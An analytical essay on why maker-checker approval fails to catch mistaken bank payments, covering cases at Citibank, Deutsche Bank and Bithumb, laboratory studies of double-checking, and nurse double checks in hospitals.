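A bad interface is the most persuasive of the other explanations. Citibank's staff had to enter a loan payoff that was not happening, override a default that sent money out of the bank, and know that the PRINCIPAL field alone did not control the principal. According to BTW Media, Citigroup's 2020 annual report listed limitations in its loan-processing systems as one of the main causes, along with human error by its employees and an outside vendor.

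The awkward interface probably caused the misreading that all three reviewers shared, and it also explains why they didn't notice the mistake. It doesn't explain why none of them knew the rule, since a maker who followed the manual could have used the same screen and kept the principal in the bank.

Training clearly failed in one sense, since three people responsible for the payment were wrong about a written instruction, but it is much less clear how it failed. Citibank may never have taught them the rule, or may have taught it once and let them forget it. BTW Media notes that the training records are not public. The approver was not generally inexperienced, having joined the bank in 2006 and managed the group since 2012.

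Fratta's long experience would have corrected his belief only if something had tested it. Furman concluded that no mistake of this size or nature appeared to have happened before. If the team had often relied on the PRINCIPAL field alone, large sums of principal would presumably have gone out before, and somebody would have found out why. So the three men had probably never tried the shortcut on a payment like this, perhaps because someone had set all three fields on the similar payments they handled. This is an inference, but it would explain how Fratta could run the group for eight years without discovering that he was wrong.

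Outsourcing is a weaker explanation. Ravi and Raj worked for Wipro, an Indian company, but they handled only Citibank's business and used Citibank email addresses. Fratta, a senior manager at Citibank itself, held the same false belief. The payment would probably still have gone out if Citibank employees had learned the procedure from Fratta and done the contractors' jobs.

FX News Group's *Citibank presents witness list in $900M payment error lawsuit* reports that both contractors worked under Fratta's supervision, so the approver was reviewing his own team's work. All three belonged to one small group with one manager, and the bank had little reason to expect that the third reviewer would understand Flexcube differently from the first. This matters more than any hesitation the contractors might have felt about challenging their manager. There is no sign that Ravi or Raj had doubts and kept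 quiet, and Raj reported the error the next morning.

The remaining possibility is that the reviewers were hurried or tired. The wires went out a little over an hour after Revlon's money arrived. It was also the middle of the night for the Wipro team in India, nine and a half hours ahead of New York. If Ravi was working there, he started on the entry at about 2:45 a.m. Tired or hurried people do skip steps. However, the first notice to the team had said the roll-up could close on either 11 or 12 August, so someone with a serious doubt might have been able to wait.

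If Ravi had known he had to set two fields and forgotten them in his haste, he should have noticed the omission when he looked at the screen again. Instead he sent the screenshots to technical support as proof that he had entered the payment correctly. Time pressure may still have made all three reviewers less likely to open the manual. An extra hour spent reading the instructions for the wash account would have helped, but rechecking the PRINCIPAL field probably would not have.

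## Other large mistaken payments and how they were found

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The people who handled the payment had no good reason to accept a huge amount, unlike the three reviewers of the earlier Revlon payment, whose plan called for a figure of almost $900 million on the form.

Citigroup mistakenly credited a client's account with $81tn. A payments employee entered the transaction, and a second official assigned to check it before the bank processed it the next morning let it through. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances ninety minutes after the credit posted, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later. No money left Citigroup. Gandel and Franklin (2025) reported this in the Financial Times article *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with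 $81tn in ‘near miss’*, based on an internal account of the event and people who knew about it.

This appears to have been a slip, the kind of error a checker should be best at catching. The intended amount had three digits and the posted amount had fourteen, a difference anyone could see without knowing what FRONT or FUND meant.

### The screen with fifteen zeros

In mid-March, a sanctions filter blocked four transactions, worth $280 in total, on their way to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Citigroup soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a backup screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen was pre-filled with fifteen zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not.

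If that is right, the maker never typed an enormous number and only left one in place. A checker who seldom saw such a screen might have taken the zeros for placeholders that the software ignores. If the maker thought so too, the error was a shared misreading as well as a slip. This is a guess, since no published account describes what the checker saw or believed.

The account of the backup screen comes from unnamed people. Citigroup has confirmed fewer details, calling the mistake an "inputting error" between two of its own ledger accounts. It told Estrada (2025), for *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, that the error was manual, but did not confirm the dollar amount.

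The zeros on the reported screen explain why the amount was enormous, but not why it was $81 trillion. Typing 280 in front of fifteen zeros gives $280 quadrillion, about 3,500 times the reported amount, and treating the last two zeros as cents still gives $2.8 quadrillion. Perhaps one of the four transactions was for a sum beginning with 81, or the employee deleted some of the zeros.

Other news articles add little confirmation, because most of them repeat the Financial Times, and some misreport it. Quartz reports that two officials were assigned to check the transaction, but Gandel and Franklin describe one person who entered it and one who checked it, so the payment got past only one checker.

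In a statement to Lake (2025) for *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, Citigroup argued that a payment of this size "could not actually have been executed" and that its preventive controls would have kept any money from leaving. That may well be true, but the transfer was between two internal accounts, so it didn't test those controls. Citigroup's defence also doesn't explain why the checker missed the error, unless the checker too was counting on a later control to stop anything absurd.

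### Five more payments

Less is public about the other cases. For each one, the table lists whatever answers have been published to the same four questions.

| Payment | Intended | Entered | Who reviewed it | What revealed the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citigroup, April 2024 | $280 | $81 trillion | A second official, who passed it | A third employee saw a problem with account balances |
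| Deutsche Bank, March 2014 | No public figure | €21 billion | A rule required at least two people to look; it failed | Unknown; the bank found the error quickly |
| Deutsche Bank, June 2015 | A net amount, no public figure | The gross amount, $6 billion | Unknown; a four-eyes rule applied | Unknown; the bank had the money back the next day |
| Deutsche Bank, March 2018 | A far smaller sum | €28 billion | Unknown; large payments were due extra scrutiny | Unknown; the bank found the error within minutes |
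| A German bank, April 2012 | €62.40 | €222,222,222.22 | A colleague, who released it | Bank staff spotted it hours later |
| Bithumb, February 2026 | 2,000 won per winner | 2,000 bitcoin per winner | Reportedly one assistant manager | Unknown; reportedly found within 20 minutes |

The earliest Deutsche Bank error was the last of the three to become public. According to Bloomberg's *Another Deutsche Bank Error Revealed* (2018), the bank sent €21 billion to the Australian financial group Macquarie as collateral, the security that one side of a derivatives trade deposits with the other. An unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed human error in the use of a collateral system, and said that a control requiring at least two people to check transactions of a certain size had also failed. This could mean that a second person looked and missed the amount, or that nobody looked. Deutsche Bank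 confirmed only that the error had happened.

Deutsche Bank responded with what the source called a "bear trap", a system that applied more scrutiny to every payment above a certain size. It was in place in March 2018, when the bank mistakenly moved €28 billion to its own account at Eurex during a routine daily adjustment. Eurex is a clearing house, which stands between the two sides of derivatives trades and holds collateral from both. AFP's *Oops...Deutsche Bank makes 28bn euro transfer in error* (2018) reports that the bank never revealed the intended sum. Christian Sewing, the chief executive, later told shareholders that the payment had been entered in euros instead of yen. If only the currency was wrong, the bank meant to move ¥28 billion, or about €215 million at roughly 130 yen to the euro.

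A Deutsche Bank spokesman told PYMNTS that staff identified the error "within a matter of minutes". DW's *Deutsche admits huge unintended transfer* (2018) reports that the bank could cancel the transfer because the money had gone to another Deutsche Bank account and not directly to a client.

In 2015, Deutsche Bank mistakenly paid $6 billion to a client, a US hedge fund. Banks usually offset a fund's trades against each other during the day and settle the difference at the close. For example, if the bank owed the fund $6 billion and the fund owed the bank $5.98 billion (an invented figure), the bank should pay the net amount of $20 million, not the gross amount of $6 billion. A junior member of the foreign-exchange sales team processed the gross amount while his boss was on holiday, according to The Irish Times' *Deutsche Bank accidently paid client €5.3bn*. The newspaper asks why the four-eyes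 rule did not catch the error, and nobody has publicly answered. The boss's absence might mean that a stand-in reviewed the payment carelessly or that no one reviewed it.

### A checker's speed, as a court recorded it

The German case of 2012 involved much less money, but it is the only one of the six with a public record of how fast the checker worked. American Banker's *Bank Worker in Germany Falls Asleep, Transfers Millions* recounts that a clerk fell asleep for an instant with his finger on the 2 key and turned €62.40 into €222,222,222.22. A colleague released the payment. The bank dismissed her and accused her of deliberately deceiving it about her work, arguing that anyone who had examined the slip would have noticed the error.

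She sued over her dismissal. The legal-advice company Deutsche Anwaltshotline (2019), summarising the Hesse state labour court's ruling, reports that she had an enormous workload on the day of the error and had checked more than 600 slips in less than 1.5 seconds each. The judges thought that such a mistake could happen under those conditions and that it justified a formal warning, but not dismissal. *Cashier asleep with finger on keyboard launched a €222,222,222 transaction* (Paterson, 2013) adds that the court wanted her reinstated, though it called her mistake serious.

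If this slip was among the 600, she could have done little more than glance at it. Even with an error as conspicuous as a long row of twos, she could not compare an amount, an account number and a name with an instruction in a second and a half. The bank had assigned two people to the payment, but in practice only the one who fell asleep had spent any length of time on it.

### Bithumb's missing approval

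Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, made a similar error with no effective second approval. It was paying out promotional prizes on 6 February 2026 when an employee entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won, Digital Today reports, so winners received 2,000 bitcoin each instead of 2,000 won (a little over a dollar). The exchange credited 620,000 bitcoin in all, worth about 60 trillion won.

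Bithumb's chief executive, Lee Jae-won, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had previously had a multi-approval payment system but had left it out during an upgrade (Financial News, 2026). Questioners at the same inquiry pointed out that only an employee at assistant-manager level had approved the payout (Kim, 2026, *Bithumb ‘ghost coin’ incident happened two more times*). Lee did not dispute this, and described the incident as a human error that arose when the company mixed two systems.

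The Bithumb error therefore can't count as a failure of four-eyes approval. It may be slight evidence in favour of such approval, since a second person might have noticed the wrong unit. But Deutsche Bank made much the same mistake with yen and euros despite its extra scrutiny of large payments, so a second approver could also have missed the error at Bithumb.

### Checking the form without judging the amount

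A checker may have passed $81 trillion because a person can check a form properly without judging the amount.

In the machinery company's wire, the checker compares the supplier's account number with the instruction, character by character. There is no point in asking whether the account number, routing number or reference is plausible, because another would look just as plausible. For the date and the settings, the checker confirms that each box contains what it should. After half a dozen such fields, the checker reaches the amount and can treat it the same way, as a string of characters to match. The form does not require the checker to think of that string as money and ask whether this customer could really owe this much.

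A checker can miss some errors even when matching carefully. In the Deutsche Bank transfer of 2018, the digits may have matched the source document while the currency did not. In the 2015 payment, the gross figure was presumably a true total from the day's trades, so a checker who looked for $6 billion in the records could have found it. Careful matching should have exposed the $81 trillion error, though, because $280 looks nothing like that figure. The checker must have either misread the zeros or not compared the amounts at all, perhaps confirming only the account, the reference and that the amount field was filled in.

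In three of these cases, a reviewer would have needed very little knowledge to judge the amount. Citigroup's credit was about 540 times its stock-market value of about $150 billion. Deutsche Bank's €28 billion payment exceeded its market value of €24 billion. Bithumb credited its customers with about 15 times as much bitcoin as it held. A reviewer who asked only "do we have this much?" would have had reason to stop all three. That question would not have helped with the $6 billion payment, because a large bank can pay that much. A reviewer would have needed to know what the fund normally received.

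**The idea that checkers confirm the other fields and skip the amount is an inference, because no published account of these payments shows it happening.** As far as anyone has reported, the money went to the intended recipient every time and only the amount or its unit was wrong. That would happen if checkers verified the account and ignored the amount, but also if they verified nothing, because makers usually get the account right without help. The pattern may also owe a lot to which errors get reported, since $81 trillion sent to the right account is far more newsworthy than $40,000 sent to the wrong one.

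The court record from Hesse supports the simpler explanation that the checker barely looked. The Revlon emails are the best direct evidence of people checking a field but not the sum, though the sum in that case was no warning sign. Both probably happen, but the public evidence doesn't show how often each does.

### Why the balances gave it away

The third Citigroup employee did not have to be more careful than the checker to notice the error. The checker saw the amount as one of several fields on a form, while the employee's job was to look at account balances. Someone who does that already has a rough idea of how large the balances should be, and $81 trillion would be far larger than any of them.

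Citigroup discovered both this error and the Revlon payment through some form of reconciliation. Two cases are not enough to show that reconciliation generally finds what checkers miss, and the banks in the other cases have not said how they noticed their errors. The two Citigroup errors were also easy to spot. If the employee had credited the Brazilian account with $2,800 instead of $280, the same review of the balances might not have revealed the mistake, at least not within 90 minutes.

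How quickly an exchange finds a mistaken payment depends on how often it checks its records. Miller (2026), in *Bithumb Announces Full Compensation Plan for Overpayment Incident*, says that Bithumb noticed its error within 20 minutes, but this is a brief market-news item, not an official finding. South Korea's financial regulator later inspected the five largest exchanges. *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (Financial Services Commission, 2026) reports that three of them compared their ledgers with their actual holdings once every 24 hours. An exchange that relied on that comparison alone could have taken most of a day to notice an error.

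### What these cases cannot show

Even one of these cases proves that a checker can miss an absurd amount, but collecting more of them won't show how often that happens. When a checker spots an extra zero and sends the payment back, the maker corrects it and newspapers don't report it. Nearly every published case is therefore one the checker missed, and that would be true whether checkers missed half of all errors or one in a thousand.

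The closest thing to a count of large mistaken payments is Citigroup's record of near misses, in which the bank processed a wrong amount but was able to recover the money. An internal report that Gandel and Franklin saw lists 10 near misses of $1 billion or more "last year" and 13 the year before. Their article appeared on 28 February 2025, so those years are 2024 and 2023. Straight Arrow News' *Citigroup’s $81 trillion transaction error raises compliance concerns* mistakenly puts the 10 in 2023, and Quartz omits the $1 billion threshold, which makes the 10 sound like all of the bank's near misses.

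Citigroup's ten near misses don't show how often its checkers fail, because the count leaves out the errors they stopped. Suppose one bank's makers enter 1,000 payments wrong by a billion dollars or more, and its checkers stop 990. The bank has ten near misses, and its checkers miss 1% of errors. A bank whose makers enter 20 such payments and whose checkers stop 10 also has ten near misses, but its checkers miss 50%. The drop from 13 to 10 also means little, since chance alone would often produce a gap of three or more between two years with the same underlying rate.

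Several former regulators and bank risk managers told Gandel and Franklin that near misses above $1 billion were unusual in the US industry, but banks don't have to report them, so there are no comprehensive public figures for comparing banks. Smaller errors are even harder to count. BusinessDay reported that two people familiar with Deutsche Bank's $6 billion payment said such mistakes were surprisingly common and only the size was rare.

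The way each case became public shows how haphazard the collection is. The public learned of Deutsche Bank's 2014 error four years later, after the 2018 transfer drew reporters' attention. The press reported Citigroup's $81 trillion credit ten months after it happened. The German case is known because the checker sued over her dismissal. Bithumb's chief executive told lawmakers about two earlier mistaken payouts, both small and recovered, only after the third became a national scandal.

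This also makes it hard to judge Deutsche Bank's bear trap. It missed at least one payment of €28 billion, a bad failure for a control aimed at large payments. It may have stopped dozens of others between 2014 and 2018, or none. The bank could find out from its own systems by comparing the number of large payments that reviewers sent back for a wrong amount with the number that reconciliation caught later. Outsiders know about only some of the payments that reconciliation caught, and not about those that reviewers sent back.

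## Laboratory experiments on two people checking the same work

Experimenters can plant errors and measure what share of them checkers catch, which can't be learned from published cases. They can also have some people check alone and others in pairs, and record how much of the work each person looks at.

Most of these experiments look for social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, notes that people in a group clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope. Loafing increases when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the partner is good at the task, and when both people do the same thing. People can also work harder in a group, for example to make up for a weak partner, so the theory doesn't settle how adding a second approver will affect the first one's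 effort.

### Two people supervising the same system

Several experiments at the Technische Universität Berlin put volunteers in charge of a simulated chemical plant. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people, nearly all students, did three jobs at once for 48 minutes. They calculated orders for chemicals, opened and closed valves to change the coolant, and supervised an automatic system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis such as "temperature high", they had to click on two readings. The system made 144 diagnoses, and each disappeared after five seconds if the participant had not started to check it.

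Some participants did all three jobs alone. The others shared the supervision with a partner who sat behind a divider, and the two could not talk. The experimenters told these participants that only the pair's result would count and that both partners would get credit for any error either one caught.

People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average. People with a partner checked 85, about 25% fewer, though they reported feeling just as motivated. If a diagnosis counts as checked when either partner checked it, the pairs covered 125. That is 13 more than a person working alone, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The pairs were ahead in the first two of twelve blocks. After that, people working alone checked more as they got used to the task, people in pairs checked slightly less, and most of the pairs' lead disappeared.

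If two people had each checked as much as a lone participant and had independently chosen what to check, they would have covered about 137 diagnoses. So the pairs added about half of what they could have.

The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the second person was useless. Only 36 people took part, some of them in pairs, yet the analysis appears to have compared 36 scores, so it probably counted each pair's score twice. With so few pairs, the study could easily have missed a worthwhile gain from adding a second person. The automatic system also never failed, so the study could measure how much people checked but not how many errors they caught.

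An earlier Berlin experiment by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) did include failures. According to Cymek and colleagues, people with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss a failure. But people working alone had checked almost everything, so a pair could not have done much better.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) compared how many failures people found when working alone and in pairs. In its two experiments, some of the people with partners thought only the team's result would be evaluated, while others expected individual feedback afterwards. The first group found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their pairs did no better than one person. Those who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person. Having a partner therefore made people loaf only when they believed nobody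 would look at their own share of the work.

Whether a 25% loss cancels the benefit of a second person depends on how good one person is. A quarter off the 90% that a lone reviewer caught in the earlier calculation leaves 67.5%, almost exactly the break-even point for two independent reviewers. But if a lone reviewer catches only 60%, a quarter off leaves 45%, and two such reviewers together still catch about 70%. In general, if p is the share that one person catches alone, the pair gains nothing when

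(1 − 0.75p)² ≥ 1 − p,

which requires p to be at least 8/9, or about 89%. **Loafing of the size measured in Berlin wipes out the second check only where a single check is already good.** On harder work the pair should stay ahead, as long as the two people don't miss the same errors.

### One person checking after another

Bank staff check a payment in turn, and the later checkers usually know what the earlier ones decided. A few experiments copy this arrangement. In most of them, both people inspect the same finished work, so the pair resembles a checker followed by an approver more than a maker followed by a checker.

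In the experiment closest to office work, Conte and Jacobs (1997) had people look for errors in a document. According to Cymek's summary, second readers spent less time on the document and missed more errors when the first reader was highly reliable, but not when the first reader was less reliable.

Cymek and Manzey (2022) used the chemical plant again for two experiments in which people inspected the quality of chemicals while doing two other jobs. In one experiment, the second inspector did not see the first inspector's verdicts, so the second check was independent, and neither inspector loafed. In the other, the second inspector saw the verdicts of a partner who was almost always right, which made it a primed check. These second inspectors cut their checking substantially, and they did not spend the time they saved on the parallel job that was theirs alone. They also missed more of the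 defects their partner had overlooked than people working alone did. The first inspectors, who knew somebody would see their verdicts, kept up their effort.

Even with primed checks, the pairs inspected more chemicals and found more defects than people working alone. A second inspector still catches some defects the first one missed, even when checking less than a person working alone would.

Cymek repeated both designs in 2024 without the competing jobs. Participants searched blurred, mammogram-like images for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. They could sharpen only a small area at a time by moving the mouse over it, which let the experimenter record where they looked and for how long. A coloured frame warned them when they had spent more than about nine seconds per image. Of the 320 images, 32 contained an E.

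In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector did not see any of the first inspector's work. In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that were presented as the first inspector's but had been scripted by the experimenter. The marks were correct for every target in the first 240 images and missing for all nine targets in the last 80, as if a reliable colleague had grown tired.

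| Share of targets found | Marks hidden (all images) | Marks shown (last 80 images) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person working alone | 40% | 36% |
| First inspector | 50% | 44% |
| Second inspector | 46% | 34% |
| Pair together | 71% | 67% |
| Pair, if the two missed targets independently | 73% | 63% |

The last row is the product of the two inspectors' average miss rates. The pairs did about as well as they would if the two inspectors' misses were independent, and far better than one person. With the marks hidden, there was again no loafing. With the marks shown, second inspectors took 7.0 seconds per image, against 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. The gap between first and second inspectors was statistically significant, but second inspectors did not differ significantly from people working alone in time, area searched or targets found.

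The second inspectors who saw their partner's marks also raised fewer false alarms, 0.4 per person compared with 1.6 for people working alone. They seem to have needed stronger evidence to mark something their partner had left unmarked. A bank approver who did the same would seldom question a payment that the checker had passed.

Cymek combined the results of people who believed they were partners but whose computers were not connected. This makes little difference when the marks are hidden, because a real pair would have exchanged nothing either. It matters more when the marks are shown, because the second inspectors had been following a perfect colleague, but their finds were combined with those of a real first inspector who found fewer than half the targets. In a real pair, the second inspector would soon have noticed how much the first was missing and might have searched harder.

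### Looking at an error without noticing it

The chemical-plant experiments measured effort by counting clicks, and a bank might similarly record how long a checker keeps a form open. An experiment on circuit boards suggests that such a record can be misleading. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search images of boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Some students worked alone, while the others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected, with the faults marked. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, and then five faults went unmarked.

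On average, people working alone found 4.2 of those five faults, and people following the robot found 3.3. Yet the two groups uncovered about the same area of each board, spent about the same time on it and reported the same effort. The experimenters suggest that people following the robot kept moving the mouse over the board but paid less attention to what they uncovered.

This is an inference from the missed faults, since nobody measured attention directly. The result is also fragile, because the published test statistic (Z = −1.83) would fall short of the usual significance threshold on a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction. Nobody in the experiment followed a human partner, so it can't show whether people loafed because they were in a team or just trusted a machine that had been right so far.

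If the explanation is right, a checker can open every field, spend the usual time on the form and still do a worse job than someone working alone. The records made it easy to identify the German clerk who spent less than 1.5 seconds on each slip, but they would not identify a checker who looked at the amount for five seconds without taking it in.

### Checking separately or together

In Berlin, the second person either saw the first person's verdict or worked without it. *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) compared independent checking with collaborative checking, in which two people check together. In the experiment, 198 people worked in pairs on a 32-minute rail control simulation, looking for trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently identified these trains more accurately.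 Because all the participants worked in pairs, the experiment does not compare either kind of double-checking with a single person's check.

Participants were also more accurate when matching two pieces of information than when combining several and judging the result. Payment checks include both kinds of work. Comparing an account number with the instruction is matching, while working out where Flexcube would send Revlon's principal required analysis. A checker's record of catching typing errors may therefore be a poor guide to how well he would do on an entry like Revlon's.

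In the half-hour simulation, interruptions were not measurably associated with performance. This is some evidence against blaming every missed error on a distracted checker, but it doesn't rule out that interruptions harm performance over a full day of payments.

### Why the results differ

The experiments give conflicting evidence on whether sharing a check is enough to make people loaf. Partners who did not see each other's results loafed in the 2016 and 2018 studies, where they worked at the same time, but not in the 2022 and 2024 studies, where they worked in turn.

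Two differences between the sets of studies could explain this. In one set, the partners worked side by side and supervised an automatic system. In the other, they worked in turn and inspected products or images. No experiment changed only the working arrangement or only the type of task, so the cause is still unknown. Workload doesn't explain it, because the 2022 participants also had two other tasks. Nor does how the experimenters judged performance, because they again told participants in 2024 that only the team's result would count.

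Studies in which the second person could see the first one's verdicts also had conflicting results. Second inspectors cut their effort sharply in a 2022 study, but in a 2024 experiment they worked about as hard as people on their own. Cymek suggests that people with several jobs are more willing to leave one of them to a partner. That is plausible, and it would make bank staff who approve payments between other tasks more likely to leave the checking to a colleague. But the 2024 experiment had only 19 people in each group, enough to detect a large difference between groups but not a moderate one. Its second inspectors were slightly quicker than people working alone and found slightly fewer targets, so they may have made slightly less effort.

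The partner's reliability explains more of the results than any other factor. Second checkers made less effort when the first person was almost always right, as in the document study and the 2022 experiment. In another experiment Cymek describes, people inspected copper components for cracks after a first inspector who visibly missed a third of the flaws. Telling the second inspectors that this colleague was highly experienced made no difference to how many flaws they found. People apparently relied more on what they saw of their partner's work than on what they had heard about it.

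Reliance of this kind differs from social loafing, in which people try less because the responsibility is shared. People who rely on a partner try less because they have learned that there is seldom anything left to find, and this can be a sensible use of time. When people check in turn, the evidence for reliance is much stronger than for loafing. A checker at a bank has good reason to rely on the maker. A maker who gets 999 payments in 1,000 right will seem at least as dependable to the checker as the scripted partners seemed to the volunteers.

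### Why people miss rare errors

Even a checker who works alone and tries hard will probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This prevalence effect became a major research topic after Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published a paper on it in 2005. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with artificial baggage scans in which the share of targets people missed rose fourfold when the proportion of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

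*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people want much more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else.

Suppose a checker misses 10% of wrong payments and wrongly queries 10% of correct ones. He then becomes more reluctant to query anything, though he is no worse at telling the two apart. In the standard model, by the time he misses 35% of wrong payments, he wrongly queries only about 1.5% of correct ones. At the bank that sends a million payments a year, 1,000 of them wrong, he would miss 350 bad payments instead of 100, but would spare his colleagues about 85,000 needless queries. That reduction gives him a reason to drift in this direction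 and his colleagues little reason to complain.

Adding a second reviewer helps less if both reviewers start missing more errors. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of bad payments let through about 10 in 1,000, but if each misses 35%, they let through about 120.

The approver's job is harder than the checker's because the checker has already removed most of the errors. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and the checker catches nine in ten of those errors, only about one in 10,000 of the payments that reach the approver is wrong. An approver who looks at 100 payments a day would receive a wrong one about once every 100 working days, or roughly every five months. In the 2024 experiment, the second inspectors who saw marks were in a similar situation, because they had no unmarked target to find for three-quarters of the session. The prevalence effect could therefore explain their reluctance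 to raise alarms, even if none of them were loafing.

Telling people after each item whether they were right makes the effect larger. When nearly everything is in order, nearly all the feedback confirms that "nothing wrong" was the correct answer. Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with such feedback may exaggerate the problem for workplaces that don't provide it. The Berlin finding that feedback prevents loafing is consistent with this, because participants there expected to hear after the session how well they had done individually. That gave them a reason to try without showing them, item by item, how rare failures were.

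The size of the effect is also uncertain for other reasons. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of items, and few went below 1%, so applying the results to one wrong payment in 1,000 extrapolates beyond most of the data. Breast screening is closer to that rate, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

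Few experiments have tested pairs of observers on rare targets. In one of them, Cymek's 2024 study, targets appeared in 10% of the images, and pairs found about 70% of the targets while one person found about 40%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared double screening with another remedy, inserting extra test images, and found that the test images did not improve sensitivity over a second screening. Both results suggest that a second person remains useful when targets are uncommon, though Cymek's pairs still missed about 30% of the targets, which is far from safe.

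### Whether a second look misses the same things

A second look adds little if people miss the same targets each time. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, tested whether they do by asking 20 students to find a T among Ls in 300 displays, each shown twice in mixed order. If misses are random, the share of targets that a person misses both times should equal the product of the two miss rates, but it should be higher if some targets are impossible for that person to find.

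Their formula for the proportion of unfindable targets is

d = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂),

where P₁ and P₂ are the miss rates on the first and second look and P₁₂ is the share missed both times. This d plays the same part as the proportion of shared misreadings in the earlier calculation. There, each reviewer alone would miss 14.5% of the errors and both would miss 5.95%, and the formula correctly returns 5%. It works only when somebody knows where all the targets are, which experimenters do and a bank checking real payments does not.

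With clear letters on a plain background, d was not distinguishable from zero. The students' misses were almost entirely random, so a second look was nearly as good as an independent second observer. This suggests that an approver who looks properly has a fair chance of seeing an extra zero that the checker overlooked. But in the experiment the same person looked twice, half the displays contained a target, and everybody knew what the target, a T, looked like.

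### From the laboratory to the payment screen

Participants in the Berlin image searches knew how to recognise all the errors. In the 2024 study, several people found each target, however hard it was. The experiments therefore provide evidence about slips but almost none about shared misreadings. Pairs found 71% of the letters because one person happened to see what the other had overlooked. The Revlon reviewers could not have caught each other's mistake this way, because they all held the same false belief.

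Bank checkers could be more careful than the volunteers because they have more at stake. A checker can lose his job, while the volunteers earned about €15 or €20, or course credit, and lost nothing by missing a target. But the risk of a rare disaster may do little to increase the effort a checker puts into an ordinary payment. Nearly all the payments he sees are correct, and he doesn't know in advance which one will matter. If he gives each of them the attention that a $900 million mistake deserves, he won't finish the day's work.

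Other differences suggest that laboratory results understate the problem. Volunteers know that researchers are studying them, and the sessions last an hour or two. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Linda Onnasch, one of the circuit-board experimenters, says that motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. This is an expert's expectation, and Cymek says in the same article that researchers still need to test their assumptions with skilled workers in real workplaces. The volunteers also worked with strangers, whereas a checker may have years of evidence that the maker is careful, and so more reason to rely on her.

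Banks have a protection that the Berlin pairs lacked, because the payment system records who approved what and each person's contribution can be traced. But people look at those records only when something goes wrong. The approver sees the maker's work, while nobody routinely looks at the approver's work before the money leaves. The 2024 experiment had the same asymmetry when the marks were shown. First inspectors, who expected someone to see their marks, took the longest over each image, and second inspectors took the least time.

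None of these experiments had a third reviewer or put a senior person last, so they don't show whether a third reviewer would try even less. Most of the studies of loafing here come from one research group, using students and a few related tasks. The experiments make it likely that an approver who sees a clean record and a colleague's consent will search less carefully than someone starting from the original instruction, but they can't be used to estimate how many wrong payments get through as a result.

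## Double checks observed in hospitals

Hospitals use a form of maker-checker approval in which one nurse prepares a drug, a second nurse checks it, and often both must sign before the patient gets it. Unlike the Berlin volunteers, these nurses are trained, know their colleagues and work long shifts, and a wrong dose can hurt a patient. Researchers have observed and recorded thousands of these checks in person, but nobody appears to have published anything similar about bank payments.

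In hospitals, as in banks, the second signature partly guards against theft. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) analysed the drug policies of 82 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. All 82 required two people to check at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, which staff might steal. Their other requirements varied. For example, 78% required a double check for children's medicines, 77% for intravenous drugs and 38% for intravenous fluids.

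### 5,140 doses in a Sydney children's hospital

In 2016, researchers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications recorded each drug and dose and how the nurses checked it, without seeing the patient's chart. A reviewer who did not know which doses were double-checked then compared the observers' records with the charts. The reviewer counted errors only in doses that nurses had given, so if second checks were stopping errors, the double-checked doses should have had a lower error rate.

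The hospital required an independent double check for most drugs. Its policy barred nurses from giving each other any details of the drug before or during the check, and included a flow chart of who should do what. The observers classed a check as independent only if the nurses did every visible step independently. If one nurse gave the other a hint at any step, they classed the check as primed.

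| | Double check required | Double check optional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses that two nurses checked | 3,332 (93.5%) | 416 (26.4%) |
| Of these, checked independently | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses, with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without one | 71 | 37 |
| Adjusted odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

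An odds ratio below 1 means that errors were less likely when two nurses checked. Where the hospital required a double check, the differences in the number of errors and in the harm they could have done were small enough to be due to chance. In Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, the research team says that robust, large-scale studies have confirmed that double-checking, as nurses do it in practice, has no safety benefit.

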